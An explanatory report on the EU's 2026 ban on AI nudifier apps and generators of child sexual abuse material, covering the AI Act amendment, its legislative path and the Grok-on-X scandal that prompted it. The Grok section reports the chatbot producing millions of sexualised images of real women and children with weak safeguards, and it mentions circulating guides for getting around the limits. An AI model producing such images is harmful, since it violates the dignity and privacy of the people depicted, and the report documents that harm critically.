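# The EU ban on AI nudification tools and sexual deepfake apps

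## What did the EU ban, and when?

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, as well as those that make realistic intimate pictures, videos or sound recordings of identifiable people who have not explicitly agreed to it. Companies may not supply such systems in the EU, and organisations and professionals may not use any AI system to make such material. The ban covers tools built to make this material, as well as general image generators supplied without adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024.

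The European Union added the ban to the AI Act through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed three existing laws, and most of its text postpones and lightens duties for companies that are unrelated to sexual images. Lawmakers explained the ban in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They described non-consensual intimate material (their term for intimate images, videos, audio and similar content made without the depicted person's consent) as sexual violence, particularly against women, and wrote that the tools for making it allow abuse at scale.

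Much of the detail is in the recitals. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. For example, the binding text requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but only a recital names specific ones, such as content filters and training a model to refuse certain requests.

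### What a nudifier does

A nudifier is an app, website or bot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image or video. The user uploads one ordinary picture, such as a profile photo, and the software keeps the face and replaces the clothes with a generated body. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, describes this as taking a single click. That is a slogan, but it is roughly right that the user needs no skill. The person in the photo is not involved and may never find out.

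The word "undress" is a little misleading, because the software has no information about the body under the clothes and invents one that looks plausible. People who know the woman in the picture will still recognise her face. Under the ban, a fake can count as realistic even if the invented body doesn't resemble the real one.

App stores are often the main route to nudifiers, and search engines are another, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026). Some websites also link to nudifiers beside information about a particular person. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes or similar material. For 22 members, they found what they call gateway sites, where a link to a nudifier appears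 next to the politician's portrait, biography or social media accounts.

AI tools with many legitimate uses can also generate sexual deepfakes. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, were able to make thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A ban limited to apps that advertise undressing would not have covered Grok, which is one reason the law's provision on missing safeguards matters.

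### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk in its overview of the Act.

| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, nudifiers | Prohibits the practice |
| High | CV-sorting software, credit scoring, AI safety parts in surgical robots | Allows it under strict requirements |
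| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure or a label |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters, AI in video games | Adds no rules |

Article 5 of the Act contains the list at the top of the table. Each entry is a prohibited practice, meaning a use or supply of AI that the Act forbids outright, regardless of any paperwork the provider completes. The Act treats high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, differently. Providers can sell these systems if they meet duties such as assessing the risks, documenting how the system works and arranging human oversight. The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

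The ban on nudifiers and tools that generate child sexual abuse material is the ninth prohibited practice by the Commission's count. The other eight have applied since February 2025 and mostly concern AI used to manipulate, judge or watch people, for instance by predicting that a person will commit a crime or scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The new ban is unusual because the harm lies in the content the system produces. Lawmakers could add it without redesigning the Act because the Act already provides for regular review of Article 5.

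Before this addition, the Act's main rule for deepfakes was the labelling requirement in the third row. A label tells viewers that a nude is fake, but it does very little for the woman depicted. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made much the same point in the Commission's press release, saying it is "not nearly enough" to remove content after the harm is done or to be transparent about it.

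Alongside the four levels, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and form the basis of many AI systems. A model is the trained core, while a system is what people use, such as a chatbot or an app. According to the Council of the EU's explainer *Artificial intelligence act*, the AI Office is part of the European Commission. The office supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems, including some that companies build on their own models. In each member state, a national market surveillance authority enforces the rules for most other systems.

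### Providers and deployers

Whether someone can break the ban depends on their role. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, covers the two roles that matter most here.

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The ban applies when providers place a system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, or put it into service, which means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use in the EU or starting to use it there themselves.

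A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that runs an image generator is a deployer, and so is a freelance photographer who uses one for work. Either would break the ban by setting out to make a sexual fake of a real person without consent, even with a lawful tool. Using a badly safeguarded generator to make landscapes would not break it.

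The exception for personal activity excludes a large group of people from the ban. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer and so does not break Article 5, although the company behind the app may. The pupil's conduct may still be a crime, since the European Union's amending regulation does not change criminal law and its recitals expressly allow for prosecution.

### From the vote to the ban

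Three institutions make most EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and later oversees how companies and governments follow them. The Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, amend the proposals and vote on them. A law passes only if both approve the same text. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires the presidents of the Parliament and the Council to sign the law, which then appears in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

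The Digital Omnibus on AI went through these last steps in under six weeks. The vote count below is from *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the final vote.

- **16 June 2026:** the Parliament approves the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.
- **29 June 2026:** the Council adopts it.
- **8 July 2026:** the presidents of the two institutions sign it.
- **24 July 2026:** the Official Journal publishes it.
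- **27 July 2026:** the regulation enters into force.
- **2 December 2026:** the ban begins to apply.

The law is a regulation, so it binds people in every member state directly. National parliaments did not have to pass their own versions of the ban, but governments must name the authorities that enforce it.

The last two dates in the list are often confused. A law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, but people have to obey a provision only from the day it applies, which can be later. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual of the three institutions, explains that the dates may be separated because people with duties under a law may need time to meet them, and new authorities may have to exist before the rules can work. Here, companies had a little over four months to add safeguards or withdraw their systems. A company that launched a nudifier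 in September 2026 did not break Article 5 by doing so, because the ban was in force but did not yet apply, though the company may well have broken other laws.

Lawmakers hurried the Omnibus into force in July to stop the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from starting on 2 August. The hurry had little to do with nudifiers. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, unless they specify another date. For the Omnibus that would have been 13 August, so lawmakers chose the third day after publication and cited the approaching 2 August date as the reason.

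*Article 113* of the amended AI Act uses both "enter into force" and "apply". It has one sentence on entry into force, then lists the dates from which different chapters apply. Even people close to the law confuse the two terms. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the text through the Parliament, said in June that the ban would "enter into force before the end of this year". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, part of an online edition of the Act, has the note "Comes into force 2 December 2026" beside the new provisions. The Council made the same mistake about the high-risk rules in its announcement of the adoption, which the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement described those rules as due to enter into force in August 2026, when they had been in force since August 2024 and were only due to apply.

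In all these cases the date is right and the intended meaning is clear enough. The Brussels Times was a day early in reporting that the ban held "from Tuesday", which was 1 December. Under the drafting manual's rule for counting time, a period begins at the start of the date given in the law, so the ban began to apply at midnight as Wednesday, 2 December began.

### Tools, not images

The ban forbids supplying certain AI systems and using AI for certain purposes. It does not itself order anyone to remove an image. A fake nude posted in November 2026 has the same legal status after 2 December as before, and so do copies that other people have saved or shared.

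Other laws govern the removal of such images, chiefly the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out how online platforms and search engines must handle illegal content, and the national laws that protect a person's image and privacy. The amending regulation does not change those national remedies. Shultz and colleagues criticise the result, noting that neither the DSA nor EU data protection law nor the Omnibus gives platforms a fixed deadline for taking such images down, while new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online still has to rely on those other laws to get it deleted, even if the app that made it is no longer on the market.

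## How common was the abuse, and why did existing law not stop it?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people whose images have been altered with nudifiers. Most of these tools give the finished image to the user in private, so outsiders see only what somebody later posts. The most detailed figures come from X, where the chatbot Grok published its images openly in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and from a set of deepfake websites that researchers searched for politicians' names. Much of this material was already illegal under EU law, but the rules mostly applied only once an image existed, and the strictest bound only the largest platforms.

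Nudifiers had been spreading for years before Grok. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical service, which asks only for an email address and gives away the first few images. Scandals followed, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nudes of girls. Millions of people in the EU were still visiting such sites when the ban began, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). A visit doesn't necessarily produce an image, so traffic figures don't measure how many people were depicted.

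### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and Grok then posted the result publicly. xAI had already introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot, and by the turn of the year X had a new feature for modifying other people's pictures.

Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found pictures of women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of the platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports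 that some images showed children suffering physical harm. According to a Futurism timeline, by 7 January users were also asking for bikinis with swastikas, and one of the women they targeted was a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

The number of images Grok posted jumped after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts may not explain the whole increase, because the editing feature was also new.

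The first apparent admission of fault came from the chatbot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix. The chatbot generated that text, so it is poor evidence of what xAI knew or was doing. A spokesperson for X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

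On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which considerably reduced the number of images but let subscribers keep making them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature further on 14 January, and the company said users could no longer ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after that, although Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

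Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the limits were circulating openly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

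### Where the figure of 3 million comes from

News reports often repeat an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. These included 101 images that probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

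The sample is large enough that the sampling error in the 65% figure is fairly small. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging who is a child could add to the uncertainty.

The Center's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition applied to men and women, with or without their consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would have counted. The EU's ban is much narrower. It requires exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures would fall outside it. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of fake nudes, and still less a count of victims.

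Conger and colleagues made a more cautious estimate. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to identify which of those were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million over nine days. The researcher Genevieve Oh arrived at 85% in a separate analysis covering 24 hours. Different periods and definitions probably explain much of the difference between the three estimates.

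Even the lowest estimate is very high. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material before it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak. That collection took years to build up, while Grok generated its images in days. The comparison is loose, since a video takes more work than a still image.

Vergnolle describes the images of children as "at least" 23,000 pieces of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the Center's data do not support a claim that strong. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it could include pictures of children in swimwear that do not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Some of the images may well have met that definition, and the European Commission is investigating that possibility.

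### The investigations

Governments reacted within days. France, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the first to investigate. *Collateral Damage*, a May 2026 analysis by Privacy International, adds Indonesia, Japan and the Philippines to the countries that investigated, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok.

The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the DSA on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including the spread of illegal content and the effects on gender-based violence. It is also checking whether X sent it a special risk report before launching those functions, as the DSA requires for changes with a critical impact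 on a platform's risks. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

That case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, when Vergnolle wrote of its outcome as still to come. This isn't unusually slow for the DSA. An earlier case against X took two years and ended in late 2025 with a €120 million fine, the first under the law. That fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and was unrelated to Grok. Musk's company is challenging it in court, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A fine over Grok would probably meet similar resistance.

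Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for X on data protection, opened a separate inquiry in February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data through Grok, built data protection into the design and assessed the likely impact beforehand. The inquiry was still under way in May, according to Privacy International.

### Members of the European Parliament

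In an audit for the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz and colleagues studied a much smaller group, the 720 members of the European Parliament. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they used Google to search for the members' names on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women in public life. They found relevant results for 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

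Shultz and colleagues describe these members as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and most of the 50 were only associated with it. The results fall into five categories.

| What the search found | Members |
| --- | --- |
| A manipulated sexual image, live on the site | 8 |
| A gateway page, linking to a nudifier beside the member's details | 22 |
| A findable result specific to the member, such as a named page, source photos or a forum request | 11 |
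| A search result whose content is no longer findable, or never existed | 37 |
| A search result from a known source that has since gone, for example after a domain seizure | 26 |

The same member can appear in several rows, so the numbers add up to more than 50. All eight members in the first row are women, which is roughly one in 35 women members. Some of the results in the fourth row may point to deleted images, and others to images that never existed, because websites sometimes use a politician's name to attract search traffic.

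The wider figure of one in six is still useful because it includes gateway pages, which make it easier to produce a fake of a particular woman, and forum requests, which show that somebody wants one. But it is not the share of women members with fake nudes online. The audit could also miss cases, since a name search on 200 websites won't find images in private chats or images posted without a name.

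The gap between women and men is harder to explain away, because women make up 46 of the 50 despite being a minority in the Parliament. In an earlier audit of national parliaments, Shultz and colleagues found an even wider gap, which grew with seniority. Women's exposure there was 33 times that of men. Members from across the political spectrum were affected.

### What the images do to people

There is much less research here on the people depicted than on the images. Shultz and colleagues cite the German organisation HateAid, which found that 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. The figure covers digital violence in general, so it can't isolate the effect of deepfakes.

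On X, the women could often see the sexualised images being made of them. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote to Grok on 5 January, under an image of herself. Older nudifiers left users to share the images themselves, but Grok published them directly on a platform where the woman's friends, colleagues or employer might be.

In the recitals of the amending regulation, EU lawmakers justified the ban by citing the possible harms, which were lasting psychological damage and violations of dignity, autonomy and private life. They also wrote that even wholly synthetic CSAM risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. This is a reason to prohibit such images even when no real child appears in them, but the recitals do not estimate how large the effect is.

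### What EU law already covered

None of the AI Act's eight original prohibitions was about making sexual images. Lawmakers attributed the later amendment to technological and social developments since the Act's adoption. That is only partly convincing, because the Spanish scandal happened in 2023, while they were still negotiating the Act.

The Act's labelling duty could not have stopped Grok either. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the duty did not yet apply in January 2026, and that the transition period for systems already on the market ended only on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply. A label would also have added very little on X, because the pictures came from Grok's own account and viewers could already tell that a chatbot had made them.

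The DSA gave regulators more legal grounds to act. It requires services that host content to let people report illegal material and to act on those reports, a procedure known as notice and action. This works only after somebody, often the person depicted, has found the image. Very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have a stronger duty to look for and reduce the risks their own services create, without waiting for a complaint. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies this duty, in Articles 34 and 35, as the basis of the Grok case.

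X is one of those platforms, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She concludes from the legal and technical links between the two services that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. In the reports, X also treated the protection of minors mainly as a question of age checks and access to the platform. In one, it called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk.

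Most nudifier sites never had to write such a report. The 200 websites in the Agora audit are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU, so only the DSA's notice-and-action rules apply to them. An image that a user makes in an app and keeps on a phone may never reach a platform. Even a very large service can be slow to remove material. Shultz and colleagues found 47 records from the deepfake site CFAKE in Google Search more than a month after authorities had seized the domain.

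Data protection law, as written, has fewer gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual fake of an identifiable person uses that person's data without one. They also consider the gateway pages unlawful. Italy's data protection authority took a similar position on deepfakes in December 2025, just before the Grok episode, and warned about Grok in January.

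Enforcement mostly starts with a complaint from the victim, who may not know that the image exists. Many operators are anonymous or based abroad. The GDPR requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce this against the operator of a nudifier. A successful erasure request removes one person's data from one web address, but the tool keeps working. Criminal law in several member states also covers making or sharing such images, though it mainly targets individual users.

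### Would enforcement have been enough?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules. Little online content is as clearly illegal as CSAM, so she treats Grok as a test of whether the DSA works at all. She also argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A new law would not necessarily stop a company from making the same choice.

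Other DSA cases support her. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) writes that the Commission has begun to examine risk assessments closely. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and neglected the risks of Temu's own service. In preliminary findings against Meta, it called the company's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". A report that leaves out an image generator looks at least as weak as those two.

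The Commission's reply that removal and labels come too late answers only part of Vergnolle's case, because the DSA's risk duty is also meant to work before the harm occurs. The better reply is that the DSA makes a large platform responsible for the risks of its service, while the ban makes the provider responsible for the tool, however small the company and wherever the images end up. In January, X restricted Grok's public account, but the app and website went on producing sexual images. Whether the DSA required X to deal with those as well depends on whether Vergnolle is right about what counts as a related system. The ban requires the provider to have adequate safeguards in all three. Lawmakers also wanted to make it clearer to companies what they may not supply.

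Vergnolle's argument is strongest for Grok, because the European Commission could already demand a proper risk assessment before launch. It is weaker for ordinary nudifiers, which the DSA's strongest duties never covered. But the ban does not make anonymous operators abroad any easier to find. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers from reaching users.

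## How did the ban get into a law meant to ease the burden on business?

The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow. Its proposal did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament added it to their versions in March 2026, after Grok had generated large numbers of sexualised images on X. The Omnibus was a convenient place for the ban because they were already hurrying to finish the law before 2 August.

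### The Commission's proposal

In early 2025 the Commission set out to make EU companies more competitive by cutting their regulatory burden, and the Omnibus was one of the results. The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs.

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 did not include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, lists 11 main changes in the proposal, including later dates for the high-risk rules and simpler documentation for mid-sized companies. None of them is a new prohibited practice. The negotiators' working document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), has four columns, for the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position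 and the final deal. The Commission's column is empty beside the recitals on the ban.

The surge of Grok images on X began about six weeks after the Commission's proposal, so the Commission could not have been responding to it. But nudifiers had already been around for years, and the Commission could have proposed a ban if it had considered one urgent.

The Commission also did no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that not everyone agreed. A ban on a whole class of AI tools doesn't fit that description, and because it came later, the Commission's preparatory work did not cover its likely costs or effects.

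### Who pushed for a ban

By 4 February 2026, a growing group of countries, including Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia, wanted the AI Act to prohibit sexual deepfakes. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) attributed this to the Grok scandal and reported that support was building in the Parliament too.

In March, Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, put the ban that France and Spain wanted into the final draft of the governments' negotiating position. Germany and Slovakia also supported it, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. Ireland's minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, later called her country "a strong and determined advocate" of the ban, in a statement quoted in Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

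Several people in the Parliament have a claim to the idea. *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU*, published by Greens/EFA, attributes the ban to an initiative by the Greens/EFA group, whose negotiator on the internal market committee was the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. He was one of the Parliament's two co-rapporteurs, who draft its position and lead its negotiations.

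These accounts are compatible, since one group can propose an idea and a rapporteur can then build a majority for it. But they come from people who stand to gain from the credit, or from the press in their home country. Bertuzzi's report is more useful because it was written before there was any success to take credit for. It describes governments and members of the Parliament acting at about the same time.

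The other co-rapporteur, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, spoke mostly about relief for companies, but she was blunt about the target of the ban. "We all know what Grok and X did a few months ago," she told reporters after the deal in May, according to Dell'Omodarme (2026), *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment*. IAPP's *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus* quotes the German member Sergey Lagodinsky, who said the effort was not only about Grok but about "how much power we are willing to give AI to degrade people".

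No government or political group seems to have openly campaigned against banning these tools, but the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* lists the ban among the contentious issues in the Parliament's position. The disagreement was probably mostly about how far the ban should cover ordinary image generators, and successive drafts narrowed it on that point.

### Why lawmakers used the Omnibus

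In February, Bertuzzi reported that legal constraints might limit the addition of new prohibitions to the Omnibus. A ban would add a new rule to a package meant to help companies apply existing ones.

Lawmakers seem to have dealt with this in the recitals. They wrote that the ban would not only prevent harm but also clarify the obligations of providers and deployers, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". The third recital uses nearly the same phrase for the purpose of the whole law. The argument about clarity is rather strained, because companies had no obligation of this kind under Article 5 until the ban created it. But it ties the ban to the stated purpose of the Omnibus, which may be why lawmakers included that argument.

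The practical reason for using the Omnibus was speed. Only a new law could stop the AI Act's high-risk duties from starting on 2 August, and companies still lacked the technical standards for meeting those duties. The Commission had published its changes to the AI Act together with a proposal on data and cybersecurity law. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explains that lawmakers dealt with the AI part separately because of the August deadlines.

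A separate law on nudifiers would have needed a new proposal from the Commission, and nothing would have forced lawmakers to finish it quickly. For comparison, the Commission published a companion proposal on data law on the same day as the Omnibus, but the European Parliament was still working on it in June 2026, when the Omnibus was ready for its final vote.

The deadline probably also made the ban harder to block. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, the Parliament treated the ban as non-negotiable in the negotiations. A government that rejected it would have risked losing the postponement, which industry badly wanted.

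### The positions of March 2026

The Parliament and the Council each had to settle a position before they could negotiate. They did so within two weeks of each other, and both positions included a ban.

- **11 March:** members of the Parliament provisionally agree on a text with a ban, as The Record reported.
- **13 March:** the member states' ambassadors endorse the Council's position.
- **18 March:** the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopt a joint report.
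- **26 March:** the full Parliament adopts its position.

According to a note by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council largely kept the Commission's proposal but added the bans and set fixed dates for the postponed rules.

The two drafts differed most clearly on children. The Council's ban covered child sexual abuse material as well as intimate images of identifiable people, while the Parliament's covered only intimate images of identifiable people, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Parliament's version would still have covered many sexual images of real children, because those children are identifiable, but not synthetic images of children who do not exist.

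Including this material created a problem for the police, who may want to generate synthetic images to infiltrate abuse networks. The governments agreed at the last minute on an exception for law enforcement. The exception still had to be written into the text when the ambassadors endorsed the position on 13 March, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

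### The negotiations and the deal of 7 May

The two institutions then met in trilogues, closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the first trilogue took place on 26 March, the same day the Parliament adopted its position.

Talks broke down on 29 April over how the AI Act should apply to products that already had their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, toys, boats and medical devices. The dispute was unrelated to sexual images. Companies complained that the Act would make them follow two sets of rules. Dell'Omodarme reports that the Parliament's centre-right majority and the German government wanted to exempt all these sectors. Centre-left members and several other governments feared that safety would suffer. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) blames the delay on the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who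 it says tried to exempt German industry.

The third trilogue lasted nine hours and ended early on 7 May with a provisional deal. The Parliament had wanted to move 12 product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, and the Council agreed to move only the one on machinery. Kokalari called it "a major battle", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. She also said she was disappointed in the member states. There are no reports of a comparable fight over the ban, which both sides had wanted since March.

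### Did fake images of Giorgia Meloni prompt the ban?

Kiorri and Yilmaz report in *The EU simplifies the AI Act and bans ‘nudifier’ apps* that AI-generated intimate images of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, circulated on social media in early May 2026, and that the ban was championed partly in response.

The images appeared too late to explain where the ban came from. At least four governments were backing a ban three months earlier, and both institutions had included one in their positions by the end of March. When the images appeared, negotiators had already held two of their three trilogues, and disagreement over machinery was holding up the talks.

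The images could still have had a smaller effect. They gave supporters a very prominent example in the last days of the talks and may have drawn more public attention to the ban. But the ban wasn't in danger of being dropped, so it is hard to see what they changed in the law. Grok fits the timing much better as an explanation, and the people who negotiated the ban named it themselves.

### How the wording changed

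The recitals explaining the ban follow the Council's draft much more closely than the Parliament's. Dell'Omodarme writes that the deal fully incorporated the Parliament's proposal for a ban, which is true of the general idea. But in the four-column table of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, the negotiators marked the Parliament's recital on the ban as deleted and reworked the Council's three recitals instead. They kept a few of the Parliament's phrases, including one about the "urgent need" for a prohibition.

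The table below compares the two March drafts, as explained in their recitals, with the final text.

| | Parliament | Council | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems | Any system that makes the images, unless effective safety measures are in place | Systems "capable" of it, meaning those intended for it and those that foreseeably do it and lack effective safeguards | Systems intended for it, and those that foreseeably do it and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards |
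| Standard for safeguards | "Effective" | "Effective" | "Reasonable and adequate" |
| List of intimate parts | None | None | Yes, including exposed female breasts |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Type of material | Images and videos | Images, videos and similar content | Images, videos, audio and similar material |

The Parliament and the Council both wanted the ban to cover more than dedicated nudifiers. Their drafts could reach a general image generator such as Grok, but both protected companies that had taken proper precautions. The Parliament proposed a broad ban with an exemption for providers and deployers that had effective safety measures, while the Council based its ban on a system's capability, which it defined narrowly.

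A determined user can produce a nude with many image generators, so without the Council's narrow definition, the word "capable" could have made a large share of the market illegal. The negotiators dropped it. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the test they adopted for tools not intended to produce such images is whether a system's design, training, capabilities or features make them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.

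The standard for safeguards softened from effective to "reasonable and adequate", which depends on both whether a safeguard works and what a company can fairly be expected to do. This helps providers, perhaps most of all those who release open-source models, because under the recitals, authorities should consider how a company distributes its system when judging how it should respond to misuse.

But the change is smaller than the two phrases suggest. The Council's draft had already described the duty as one "of means rather than ends", so a provider would not have broken the ban just because one image got through. The final text is also stricter in some respects. Safeguards must "reliably" prevent the images, and providers must correct misuse they observe or that others report.

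Both March drafts referred to intimate parts without listing them, so when the negotiations continued in April it was still open whether the ban would cover a fake topless picture of a woman. This mattered because such pictures are among the most obvious things to make with a nudifier. The text signed in July, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists them as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae".

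The negotiators put this list in a recital, so Article 5 itself refers only to "intimate parts". McNamara acknowledged at the press conference in May that the list "is in the preamble".

They also added an exception for testing. Companies and researchers often test a system by trying to make it produce harmful output, which is known as red-teaming. Testing for child sexual abuse material in this way could itself have broken the ban, so the final recitals allow it where national law permits and the purpose is to check whether the system complies.

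### The final votes

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release did not break the vote down by political group. Members voted on the Omnibus as a whole, so the result is a poor measure of support for the ban. A member who strongly supported the ban could have abstained because the Omnibus weakened the duties on business.

The two co-rapporteurs presented the law differently in the debate. Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". In her remarks published by the Parliament, she mentioned only the part of the ban about child sexual abuse material. McNamara emphasised the "outright ban" on nudification apps and said he was proud that the Parliament had fought for it.

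The Council adopted the law on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, presented the two halves of the law as complementary and said technological progress "must always go hand in hand" with the protection of fundamental values.

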